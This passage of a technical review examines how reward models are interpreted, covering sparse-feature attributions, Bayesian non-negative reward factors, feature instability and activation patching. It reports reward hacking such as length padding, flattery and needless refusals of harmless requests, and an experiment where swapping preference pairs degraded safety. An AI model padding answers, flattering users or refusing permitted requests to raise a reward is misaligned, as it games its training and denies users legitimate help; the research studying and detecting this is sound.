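| Largest gap in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 pairs, 0.5% of the data, lowered the safety score by nine points. Swapping 5% of the data, selected by reward gap, also damaged safety, but it ruined the chat score as well. The larger model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the features locate pairs that matter for safety.

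The reverse experiment had smaller effects. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked least useful for safety raised the score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more pairs generally did not raise it further, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare but informative examples.

Neither experiment measures how many points a feature adds to an answer's score. The ranking formula never uses the reward head, and the altered data were used to train new models, so the results mainly concern what models learn from the data. The comparisons also leave out a simpler way of choosing safety-related pairs, such as having GPT-4o rate the answers directly.

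### Edits that raised the score

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), posted on the Alignment Forum, Logan Riggs removed features from a reward model and also edited the answers it scored. The reward model was a GPT-J network with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's human preference data. Jannik Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each. Riggs used a fast approximation to find the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most, then removed them one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

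One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that phrase from an example raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised repeated text and parts of web addresses. Edits based on positive features also raised scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did saying that the user was right and the assistant wrong. Because these edits test the features in the text itself, they are stronger evidence than a plausible label.

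A reader then checked the training pairs in which only one answer contained "https://" and found that people had preferred that answer 199 times and rejected it 940 times. The model's penalty for web addresses therefore has a clear source in the data.

The features did not fully account for the reward differences. Removing the web-address features did not close the reward gap between an answer with a made-up address and an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing several features for repetition or apology also left part of the difference unexplained. Features for film titles and famous names seemed important, but Riggs could not use them to change a score. He also studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of about 155,000.

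Another reader asked whether the method beats what AI developers already do, which is to look at high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess. Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also help to isolate an effect. For example, a researcher who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove the final full stop, and the features would show that the edit changed two things. Riggs had not compared the two methods. The reader who had checked the training data also suggested that the model might judge ordinary answers more sensibly than these artificial ones, and Riggs agreed that this was likely for some of the examples.

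### Recovering a reward from a trained policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, address the case where the reward model is not available. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), so a comparison of a language model before and after training contains information about the reward. They train a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. The probability it assigns to answer i is

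e^(R_i) / Σ_j e^(R_j),

where R_i is the score it gives that answer. The scores that solve this task equal the original reward up to a change of scale and a constant for each prompt.

To test the method, they trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each one from 50,000 prompts. The rank correlation between recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They then trained a new model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model trained on the true reward in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

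They then applied the sparse-feature formula to the recovered reward and looked for features involved in reward hacking. This requires about 100 to 500 known hacked answers. A feature counts as suspicious if its average contribution to those answers is positive and at least two standard deviations above its usual level. They found 22 such features for length bias, whose GPT-4o labels fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. They found 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals and hedging.

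The total contribution of these features distinguished hacked from normal answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward itself. Simple rules reached 0.79 for length bias but only 0.58 and 0.63 for the other two kinds of hacking. An ordinary classifier trained on the same hacked answers would have been a fairer comparison, since neither the reward nor the simple rules used those answers.

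In the strongest check, Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on the suspicious features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while proper refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Five other methods of limiting reward hacking left harmless refusals at 14.5% or more. The features therefore helped repair the model, but they belong to the recovered network, which may separate the two models' answers by side effects of training that the original reward never favoured. Beigi and colleagues reply that they don't need the exact original reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour. They also concede that the need for known examples limits the method's use against unexpected kinds of hacking.

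### What reconstruction leaves out

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reduce its error in every direction equally, but the reward head is more sensitive to some directions than others. In the example with w = (2, 1), errors of (0.2, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) are the same size, but the first leaves the score unchanged and the second changes it by one point. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss much of what determines the reward.

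Beigi and colleagues add a second penalty during training, λ(w·h − w·ĥ)², where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h and λ sets the penalty's strength. This makes the contributions add up to the score more accurately, but it doesn't show that the features are the right ones, because this penalty also depends only on the rebuilt activations.

The choice of layer makes this harder. Apart from reconstruction error, the formula is exact only for the final activations, which the reward head takes as input. In the preference-model study, autoencoders for later layers reconstructed activations less accurately and had less interpretable features, and Riggs suggested that late activations might not be sparse sums of features. Working at an earlier layer leaves out later processing. In Skywork, Nadaf found that a preferred answer's lead reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.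 SAFER's autoencoder uses activations from 75% of the way through its models. SARM avoids the problem by removing the later layers. Nadaf had not yet tested how much of a reward a few features can explain, and listed this as a priority.

### Labels written by language models

Language models wrote or rated the feature labels in SARM, SAFER and IR³, usually after reading the texts that activated a feature most. A feature can also be weakly active in many other texts, and the label may not describe those activations even though they add to scores. An air analyst takes a similar risk by naming a factor after its largest chemical species.

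Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's for 500 random features. The ratings matched exactly for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points on the five-point scale. But the people and GPT-4o read the same example texts, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o judged those texts much as people do. It doesn't test whether the label fits the feature in other texts. Shi and colleagues respond to the concern that a feature may mean different things in different contexts by saying that they compare chosen with rejected answers, filter out features with mixed meanings, and claim only to describe safety within a particular data set.

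Movva and colleagues tested their labels on new examples. A second language model read each label and judged which answer in a pair had more of the property. The researchers kept the label only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature over 300 pairs. The test excludes labels that are no better than chance, but it is lenient because, even with a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Such a label accounts for only 3% of the feature's variation. The researchers describe the labels as a starting point and advise users to look at examples with both high and low values.

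They also compared the labels with the reasons annotators had written for their choices. The method had not used these reasons. A language-model judge found that at least one of the roughly four active features matched the stated reason in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The active features did clearly better, but the rate for inactive features shows how easily a broad label can seem to explain a choice.

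## Non-negative reward factors and the uncertainty of reward attributions

Duan and colleagues train a reward model whose score is a sum of non-negative factors, rather than splitting up a finished model. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) is the closest published counterpart to positive matrix factorization (PMF). It also treats the factors and their weights as uncertain, so it could in principle supply the error intervals that the sparse-feature methods lack.

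### How the model builds a score

The score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = Σ_k θ_k Φ_k,

where θ_k is the strength of factor k in that answer and Φ_k is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative, and there are 1,024 factors. The strengths correspond to PMF's contributions (G) and the weights to its profiles (F), except that each profile has only one entry, the number of points per unit.

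A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The prior here is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. With the settings in the published algorithm, it is the exponential distribution with an average of 1, which favours values near zero. The updated distribution, or posterior, is too hard to calculate exactly, so Duan and colleagues approximate it with Weibull distributions, which also cover only positive numbers and are easy to sample from. Training repeats four steps:

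1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and produces its usual activations.
2. A small network converts the activations into a Weibull distribution for each strength θ_k. Another set of learned numbers defines one for each weight Φ_k.
3. The program draws a value from every distribution and adds up the products to get a score.
4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and the algorithm adjusts the learned numbers to make the labelers' choices more probable.

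The algorithm also adds a penalty when the Weibull distributions move away from the prior. The penalty's weight, η, is 0.00001, which gave the best average accuracy on four test sets.

### Accuracy and length bias

With 40,000 preference pairs and Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, BNRM chose the preferred answer more often than an ordinary reward model did. It also beat an average of three ordinary models trained from different random seeds:

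| Test set | Ordinary model | Average of three | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as the training data) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The gains were smaller with better starting models. They were 2.7 to 4.0 points with the newer Gemma-2-2B, and refining the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model added half a point on RewardBench.

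Some of BNRM's advantage, including how quickly it learned, could come from its learning rate rather than its factors, since the paper lists a rate five times that of the ordinary models. When Duan and colleagues cut η to a tenth of its usual value, RewardBench accuracy was practically unchanged at 72.7%, so the prior probably contributes little to the gain on that test.

RM-Bench Hard consists of pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. On these answers, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM, although BNRM was not explicitly trained to ignore length. But accuracy on the same pairs rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%. BNRM still scored the worse answer higher in nearly two thirds of the pairs, so a low correlation with length does not show that a reward model has stopped rewarding padding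 and formatting.

Duan and colleagues also used BNRM to train two language models and tested them on eight benchmarks. The averages they print for the original models do not match the individual results:

| Language model | Original, as printed | Original, recalculated | After training with BNRM | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83 | 67.51 | 74.98 | 7.5 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68 | 62.08 | 62.25 | 0.2 |

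The printed gains are 12.2 points for the first model and 6.6 for the second. A reading test and a trivia test account for 94% of the first model's gain. The trivia score rose from 33% to 72% after training on general instructions, which more likely reflects a change in how the model formats its answers than new knowledge. The second model's gain almost disappears when recalculated, and four of the five competing reward models gave it higher averages than BNRM did. In a small blind comparison, however, two human experts preferred the trained Llama model's answers in 51% of cases and the original's in 31%.

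### What the factors reward

Duan and colleagues describe two ways the weights help. In 64.9% of test pairs, the preferred answer already scores higher on the strengths alone, and the weights enlarge its lead. In another 25.5%, the wrong answer scores higher on the strengths alone, and the weights suppress the misleading factors.

Together these cases make up 90.4% of the pairs. The counts appear to come from RewardBench, where the Gemma-2B version averaged 72.5%, so many of the "corrected" pairs may still be in the wrong order.

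The split between the two cases also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, which only the prior fixes. Suppose the preferred answer has strengths of 3 and 1, the rejected answer has 1 and 4, and the weights are 2 and 0.5. The strengths alone add up to 4 and 5, which favours the rejected answer, but the scores are 6.5 and 4, so the weights appear to correct an error. Doubling the first factor's strengths and halving its weight leaves the scores the same, but the strengths then add up to 7 and 6, so the weights appear to enlarge a correct lead. The number of points each factor contributes is the same in both versions, so it is safer to report.

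To name the factors, Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 read the answers that activated each one most. Three of the 20 factors with the largest weights were:

| Factor | Weight | GPT-5's description |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | 0.0302 | Mishandled safety and low-quality replies |
| 238 | 0.0293 | Very short answers and refusals |
| 491 | 0.0289 | Step-by-step instructions |

The answer with the highest strength on factor 343 is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Labelers rejected it, but the factor still adds to its score, because every active factor in a non-negative model does. The refusal can get a low score only if other factors add too little. An attribution would correctly show that factor 343 raised the score, but a reader could easily conclude that the reward model gives needless refusals high scores. Duan and colleagues warn GPT-5 in their prompt that a positive weight does not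 make a factor good.

### The claim that the factors are unique

An appendix to the BNRM paper argues that the factorization is guaranteed to be unique, apart from the factors' order and scale. It cites Gillis and Rajkó and says the model's sparse, non-negative design meets their conditions for uniqueness.

The cited theorems do not support this, because they concern tables with several columns and mostly assume that the number of factors equals the table's rank, the number of independent patterns in it. BNRM has 1,024 factors and one column, the score. Gillis and Rajkó's necessary condition for uniqueness, described earlier for air samples, requires each factor in any pair to affect some column that the other does not. With a single column, any two factors with positive weights fail this condition, so the theorem implies that the factorization is not unique.

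Suppose two factors each have a weight of 1, and an answer has strengths of 2 and 4. If half of the second factor's strength moves to the first in every answer, this answer's strengths become 4 and 2. Every answer keeps its score, so both versions fit the preference data equally well, but the first factor's share of this answer's score rises from 33% to 67%. The exponential prior also gives both versions the same density, because it depends only on the total strength, which is 6 in both cases.

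BNRM has an advantage here because a network has to calculate the strengths from the text, so it can't assign them arbitrarily to each answer. Training may reliably settle on one of the many solutions. Experiments can test whether it does, and Duan and colleagues trained four more versions for comparison: two repeat runs, one version with a different language model, and one trained on different data.

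They report that seven groups of factors, such as safety refusals and step-by-step guidance, recurred in all settings, but their table shows only four of the seven in every setting. One repeat run lacked two groups. The other repeat run and the run with a different language model each lacked one. Some factors also appear in several groups. In one run, for example, they count factor 823 as both a safety refusal and direct compliance with an unsafe request. The comparison matches factors by their descriptions, not by the points they give to the same answers, so it shows that similar themes recur but not that attributions would agree.

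### What the posterior covers

The Weibull distributions describe only the uncertainty in the strengths and weights around one solution, with the underlying language model held fixed. The posterior from one run doesn't show whether another run would find different factors.

The distributions are also independent of each other. When two factors usually occur together, the data may determine their combined weight well but not each factor's share, so a higher weight for one requires a lower weight for the other. Independent distributions cannot represent this trade-off and generally make each weight look too certain.

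Standard Bayesian calculations of this type weight the penalty on an answer's strengths equally with the evidence from the labels, but the formula as printed multiplies the penalty by 0.00001, a value chosen for accuracy. The width of the resulting distributions depends partly on that choice, and the experiments do not test whether the width is correct.

Such a test would follow the standard in *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods. The standard requires a reward model's upper and lower confidence bounds to be calibrated against the true preference probabilities. In related tests, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and several alternatives usually helped to identify the more reliable predictions, but their performance varied across data sets and measures. These tests concern the total score, but several models could agree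 closely on that score and still divide it differently among features.

### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide more evidence on repeated runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called a feature "shared" if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

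Two later papers are more optimistic. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can make features consistent by choosing the right design and settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders to estimate how often each feature reappears.

| Study | Network | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
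| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared between two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared between two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 between paired features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average 75% chance of a similar feature in another run |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Larger dictionaries share fewer features, and an average similarity of 0.80 can include many poor matches. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the highest consistency, so their figure is achievable but not necessarily typical. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, an easier test than the one Paulo and Belrose used. In their data, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% in at most 5%. The review *Understanding AI from the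 Inside* (2026) concludes that often fewer than half the features stay the same, and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

A feature can have a good label without being stable across training runs. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Even with nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in none of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still received high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across seeds.

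More training data helps only partly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality with the smaller samples, so it is a poor guide to whether the features have stabilised. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

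Rare features are the least reliable, which is a problem for anyone looking for unusual biases in a reward model. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

Gerasimov and colleagues reply that the unstable features have little effect. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, and many respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and word fragments. This is reassuring for next-word prediction, but none of these experiments used a reward model. Surface patterns matter more there because exclamation marks and bold text can raise the score, so an analyst would have to check the unstable features' effect on the reward itself.

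Gerasimov and colleagues also explain why many features change between runs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace, or set of directions, in each run. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Each run represented the same plane with different features, much as rotations of a PMF solution fit the data equally well with different factors.

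This suggests reporting some attributions for groups of features. A group's total, like the full sum over features, depends only on what its features reconstruct together, so two runs can give the same total even if they divide it differently. For example, "punctuation and formatting added 1.2 points" could be reproducible even when a separate figure for exclamation marks is not.

A different way of calculating the features may also make them more consistent. An ordinary autoencoder estimates all the feature strengths in a single pass, whereas *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) solves a small optimization problem for each input. This raised the consistency of the dictionary by 17.6% and that of the strengths by 35.9%, compared with the average of six kinds of autoencoder.

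### Reward models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

The reward model also depends on how its developers trained it. *Helping or Herding?* compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data. Their scores diverged on other kinds of data, especially when the underlying language models had been pretrained from different seeds. Disagreement also tended to increase as a policy was trained to score higher on one of them. An attribution made on ordinary answers may therefore apply poorly to the unusual answers the policy produces later in training.

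*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) partly trained a reward model, froze its language model, and trained ten separate reward heads on top. The ten resulting models had the same internal features and differed only in how they weighted them, but how much higher they scored the accepted answer than the rejected one still varied substantially. Arbitrary constants alone can't explain this variation, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other and so have no effect on preferences.

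The choice of language model can change which values a reward model favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. In one comparison, where the same developer had used the same preference data for both models, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

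Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any reward training. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference persisted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related but smaller effect, in which reward models ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did.

An analyst who resamples the preference data but always starts from Llama would miss the variation that comes from the choice of base model. This variation resembles modelling error in air-pollution source apportionment, which an analyst cannot detect just by collecting more samples.

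### Resampling the preferences

The three error methods used with PMF (bootstrap, displacement and their combination) can be adapted to rewards. The adaptation proposed below is not an established procedure, and its examples use invented numbers, but parts of it have precedents. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gave each reward model in an ensemble a new random reward head and a random weight of 0 or 2 for each comparison, then retrained the whole network. These weights have a mean and variance of 1, nearly the same as the number of times an ordinary bootstrap draws each comparison.

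For attributions, the bootstrap would work as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of answer pairs that will not be used for training.
2. Resample the training prompts, keeping all comparisons for a prompt together. This plays the same role as resampling blocks of consecutive days in air data. If a few annotators supplied most of the labels, resample the annotators too.
3. Train a new reward model from a new seed, and split its scores into features.
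4. For each fixed pair, record how many points each feature adds to one answer's lead over the other.
5. Match the features to those of the original model, and count those without a match.
6. Repeat, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of each feature's points.

The difference between two answers' rewards does not depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero. An analyst can therefore report, for example, that length adds between 0.4 and 1.9 points to answer A's lead over answer B in the middle 90% of the retrained models.

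In step 5, the analyst can match features by comparing the points that two features give to the same answer pairs, using the uncentered correlation from EPA's software. The autoencoder studies compared the features' directions, but that cannot be done here because retraining changes the network and the meaning of its activations. The set of pairs has to be large, because unrelated features can correlate by chance over a small one. If BNRM's 1,024 factors gave random, normally distributed points, the best match for a given factor would have a correlation of about 0.3 over 100 pairs and about 0.07 over 2,000.

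The count of unmatched features should exclude those that have stopped working. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) removes features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Suppose a padding feature that passes this filter has no match in 30 of 100 retrained models. The interval from the other 70 describes only the models in which the feature reappeared, so the analyst should report the 30 failures alongside the interval.

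### Displacing one feature's weight

Displacement has a clearer statistical basis for preference labels than for activations, because the Bradley–Terry formula assigns a probability to every label. The analyst fixes one feature's weight at a value v, refits all the other weights, and calculates

D(v) = 2 × [L(v) − L_min],

where L(v) is the preference loss added up over all pairs and L_min is the loss with no weight fixed. Statisticians call this a profile likelihood. The values of v for which D(v) is at most 3.84 form an approximate 95% interval. The number 3.84 is 1.96 squared, which is why it is so close to the minimum of 4 used for PMF.

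In the simplest case, with a single feature, labelers compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include an example, and they prefer the answer with the example 80 times. The best estimate of the feature's weight is log 4, or 1.39 points. The interval runs from 0.92 to 1.90, slightly further above the estimate than below it.

With several features, refitting shows how far one can stand in for another. Suppose longer answers usually contain more detail. If the analyst fixes the weight for length too low, the refit raises the weight for detail, and the loss hardly changes. In the standard approximation for large samples, the standard error of each weight is

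SE = SE₀ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the two features' differences within pairs and SE₀ is the standard error if they were uncorrelated. For ρ = 0.95 this gives 1/√(1 − 0.9025), or 3.2.

| Correlation | Standard error grows by a factor of | Data needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 10.3 times |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 times |

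Suppose the estimated weight for length is 0.5 and its standard error would be 0.1 without the correlation. The interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. A correlation of 0.95 widens it to about −0.1 to 1.1, so we can't tell from the data whether the model rewards length at all. Independent posterior distributions, like those in BNRM, would tend to give the narrow interval.

The sum of the two weights remains well determined. If both features have the same scale, its standard error is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times SE₀, or 1.01 SE₀ at a correlation of 0.95. The analyst could therefore report how much the model rewards length and detail together, and say that the data are not enough to divide that total between them.

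Statistical theory gives similar intervals more quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that learning from comparisons amounts to regression on the differences between answers' features, so standard methods give confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two answers. These methods assume that the model of the labelers is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for variation among the people giving feedback and finds that this adds a term to the variance. Intervals that ignore this variation will be too narrow. For the same reason, 3.84 is probably too low a limit when a few people supplied most of the labels. This limit is also only approximate for a non-negative weight near zero.

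Displacement works best when the analyst refits only the last set of weights and holds the features fixed. That refit is a logistic regression, which has a single lowest loss that a computer can find precisely. Refitting a whole neural network is less practical because, with 80,000 pairs, a D of 3.84 corresponds to a rise of only 0.000024 in the average loss, and two training runs with different seeds could easily differ by more than that.

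### Cost

Duan and colleagues report that full training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 80,000 pairs took 11.7 hours for an ordinary reward model and 11.9 hours for BNRM. The estimates below use the shorter time and assume the same hardware, 20 features to displace, and ten refits per feature.

| Procedure | Full trainings | Small refits | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap with 100 resamples | 100 | None | 1,170 hours |
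| Displacement, last weights only | None | 200 | None beyond the original model |
| Displacement, whole network | 200 | None | 2,340 hours |
| Combined method with 50 resamples, last weights only | 50 | 10,000 | 585 hours |
| Combined method with 50 resamples, whole network | 10,000 | None | 117,000 hours, or 13 years |

If the features come from an autoencoder, the analyst would also need to train a new one for each network, and the times don't include that training. The small refits should take little compute once the features are stored.

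Freezing the language model and retraining only the reward head also greatly reduces the compute needed for the bootstrap. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But the frozen layers produce the same features in every resample, so the result omits the variation between seeds and between base models. Reward models differ considerably when their pretraining differs, so ten full retrainings on each of three base models would probably be a better use of limited compute. This would take about 350 hours if the models were of similar size.

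## Testing attributions by intervention and by planted preferences

A breakdown can add up exactly to the score and still mislead about what would happen if a layer's output were removed. Suppose an early layer of a reward model detects that an answer is correct and stores this in a direction to which the reward head gives no weight. A later layer uses the stored signal to add 5 points. The exact sum over layers assigns all 5 points to the later layer and none to the early one, but removing the early layer's output would also lower the score by 5 points. Now suppose a third layer would make up 4 of those points if the later layer's output were removed. The breakdown stays the same, but that removal would lower the score by only 1 point.

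A source's contribution to a reward can differ from the impact of removing that source, as it can with air pollution. Researchers can measure the impact by changing the activations or the text and scoring the answer again. They can also plant a preference in the training data, so that they know what a correct attribution should show.

### Swapping activations between two answers

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one answer with the activity recorded from another. Nadaf used it in April 2026 to check attributions for Skywork and ArmoRM, both of which have about 8 billion parameters:

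1. Score a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and save the output of every layer.
2. Score the preferred answer again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the rejected answer.
3. Record how much the score changes.
4. Repeat for all 64 components. These are 32 attention layers, which pass information between words, and 32 MLP layers, which process each word separately.

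Nadaf then ranked the components by patching effect and by attribution, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Category of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
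| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution had predicted the effects of patching, the correlations would have been near 1. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the top three components by attribution were the last three MLP layers, with 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The top three by patching were the first two MLP layers, with 30.3 and 11.5 points, and the first attention layer, with 6.1. Late MLP layers had almost no patching effect.

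Nadaf's explanation is that the network has redundant pathways. Other layers can compensate for a late layer, but later layers can't recover what an early layer failed to supply. This is plausible for most of the network, but it can't explain why the last MLP layer had so little effect, because no layer follows it and only the final rescaling could compensate.

Part of the gap may come from how the two methods handle token position. Attribution uses only the last token, while the patch overwrites activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its original activations, so patching the last MLP layer cannot change the score. Patching the first layer mixes two unrelated texts token by token. The resulting change of 30 points is nearly five times the average lead of preferred answers in that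 category (6.4 points), so the patch probably did more than remove whatever made the answer better.

Such mixtures may also push activations outside their normal range and trigger behaviour that never occurs with real text. Nadaf's library can flag unusual activations by their distance from the average, scaled by how much they normally vary, but the comparison used ordinary patches without this check. The default limit of 2 looks too strict anyway, because by the standard formula a normal list of 4,096 activations is typically about 64 from the average.

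The experiment was also small. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, and one extreme component can change it. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, but the rank correlation was only +0.125. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so covering all 695 pairs in the study would take about 350 hours per model. The components were whole layers, which each handle many features, so the result doesn't directly test the sparse-feature formula. The experiment gives a good reason not to treat an attribution as an effect, but it is weak evidence about how much the two usually differ.

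### Adding a concept to the activations

Another of Nadaf's experiments seems to show much better agreement. To find a direction v for a concept such as "agreement", the library averages the difference in activations between examples that show the concept and examples that don't. It then adds αv to an answer's activations, with α between −2 and 2. For every concept, Skywork's score changed almost perfectly linearly with α.

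By default, however, the library takes the direction from the final layer and adds it there, just before the reward head. Apart from the final rescaling,

w·(h + αv) + b = r + α(w·v),

so the line has to be straight. Its slope is the length of w times the cosine similarity between w and v. The published figures fit this closely:

| Concept | Cosine similarity to w | Slope (points per unit) | Slope ÷ similarity |
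|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the slopes add almost nothing to the similarities, which Nadaf had calculated without changing any activations. Adding the direction at an early or middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers would then process it.

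The labels are also doubtful, because confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions raise the score. Perhaps the examples that showed either concept were also longer or better written than those without it.

ArmoRM's slopes were at most about 1% the size of Skywork's, but so were its scores. The slope per unit of "helpfulness" was 13% of the average lead on helpfulness pairs for Skywork and 10% for ArmoRM.

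### Rewriting an answer twice

Editing the text avoids having to interpret a direction. A researcher can ask a language model to make an answer longer or more cheerful without changing anything else. But language models also correct spelling and tidy formatting, and sometimes change the content, and these extra edits affect the reward model's score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. If an answer has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The estimated effect is then

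R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once),

where R is the reward model's score. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and the benefit of the correction cancels. For an answer without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the order of the subtraction is reversed.

The table shows the results of both methods on three of the paper's examples. The first uses the reward model FsfairX, and the other two use ArmoRM, whose scores are much smaller.

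| Example | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review full of typos: does starting with a vowel matter? | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Untidy answer about video games, made longer, then shorter | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Request to explain "task rabbit", made positive, then negative | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | +0.031 | +0.014 |

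In the last example, the original response was to ask the user what "task rabbit" meant. The rewriter was supposed to make this more positive but explained the term instead, and the explanation stayed in the second rewrite. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would have attributed the reward for answering the question to the cheerful tone.

The correction greatly reduces the estimated effect of length. The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples in which the rewriter changed the length of an answer. Across these examples, greater length adds an average of 0.019 to ArmoRM's score with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The second figure is too small to distinguish from zero with eight examples.

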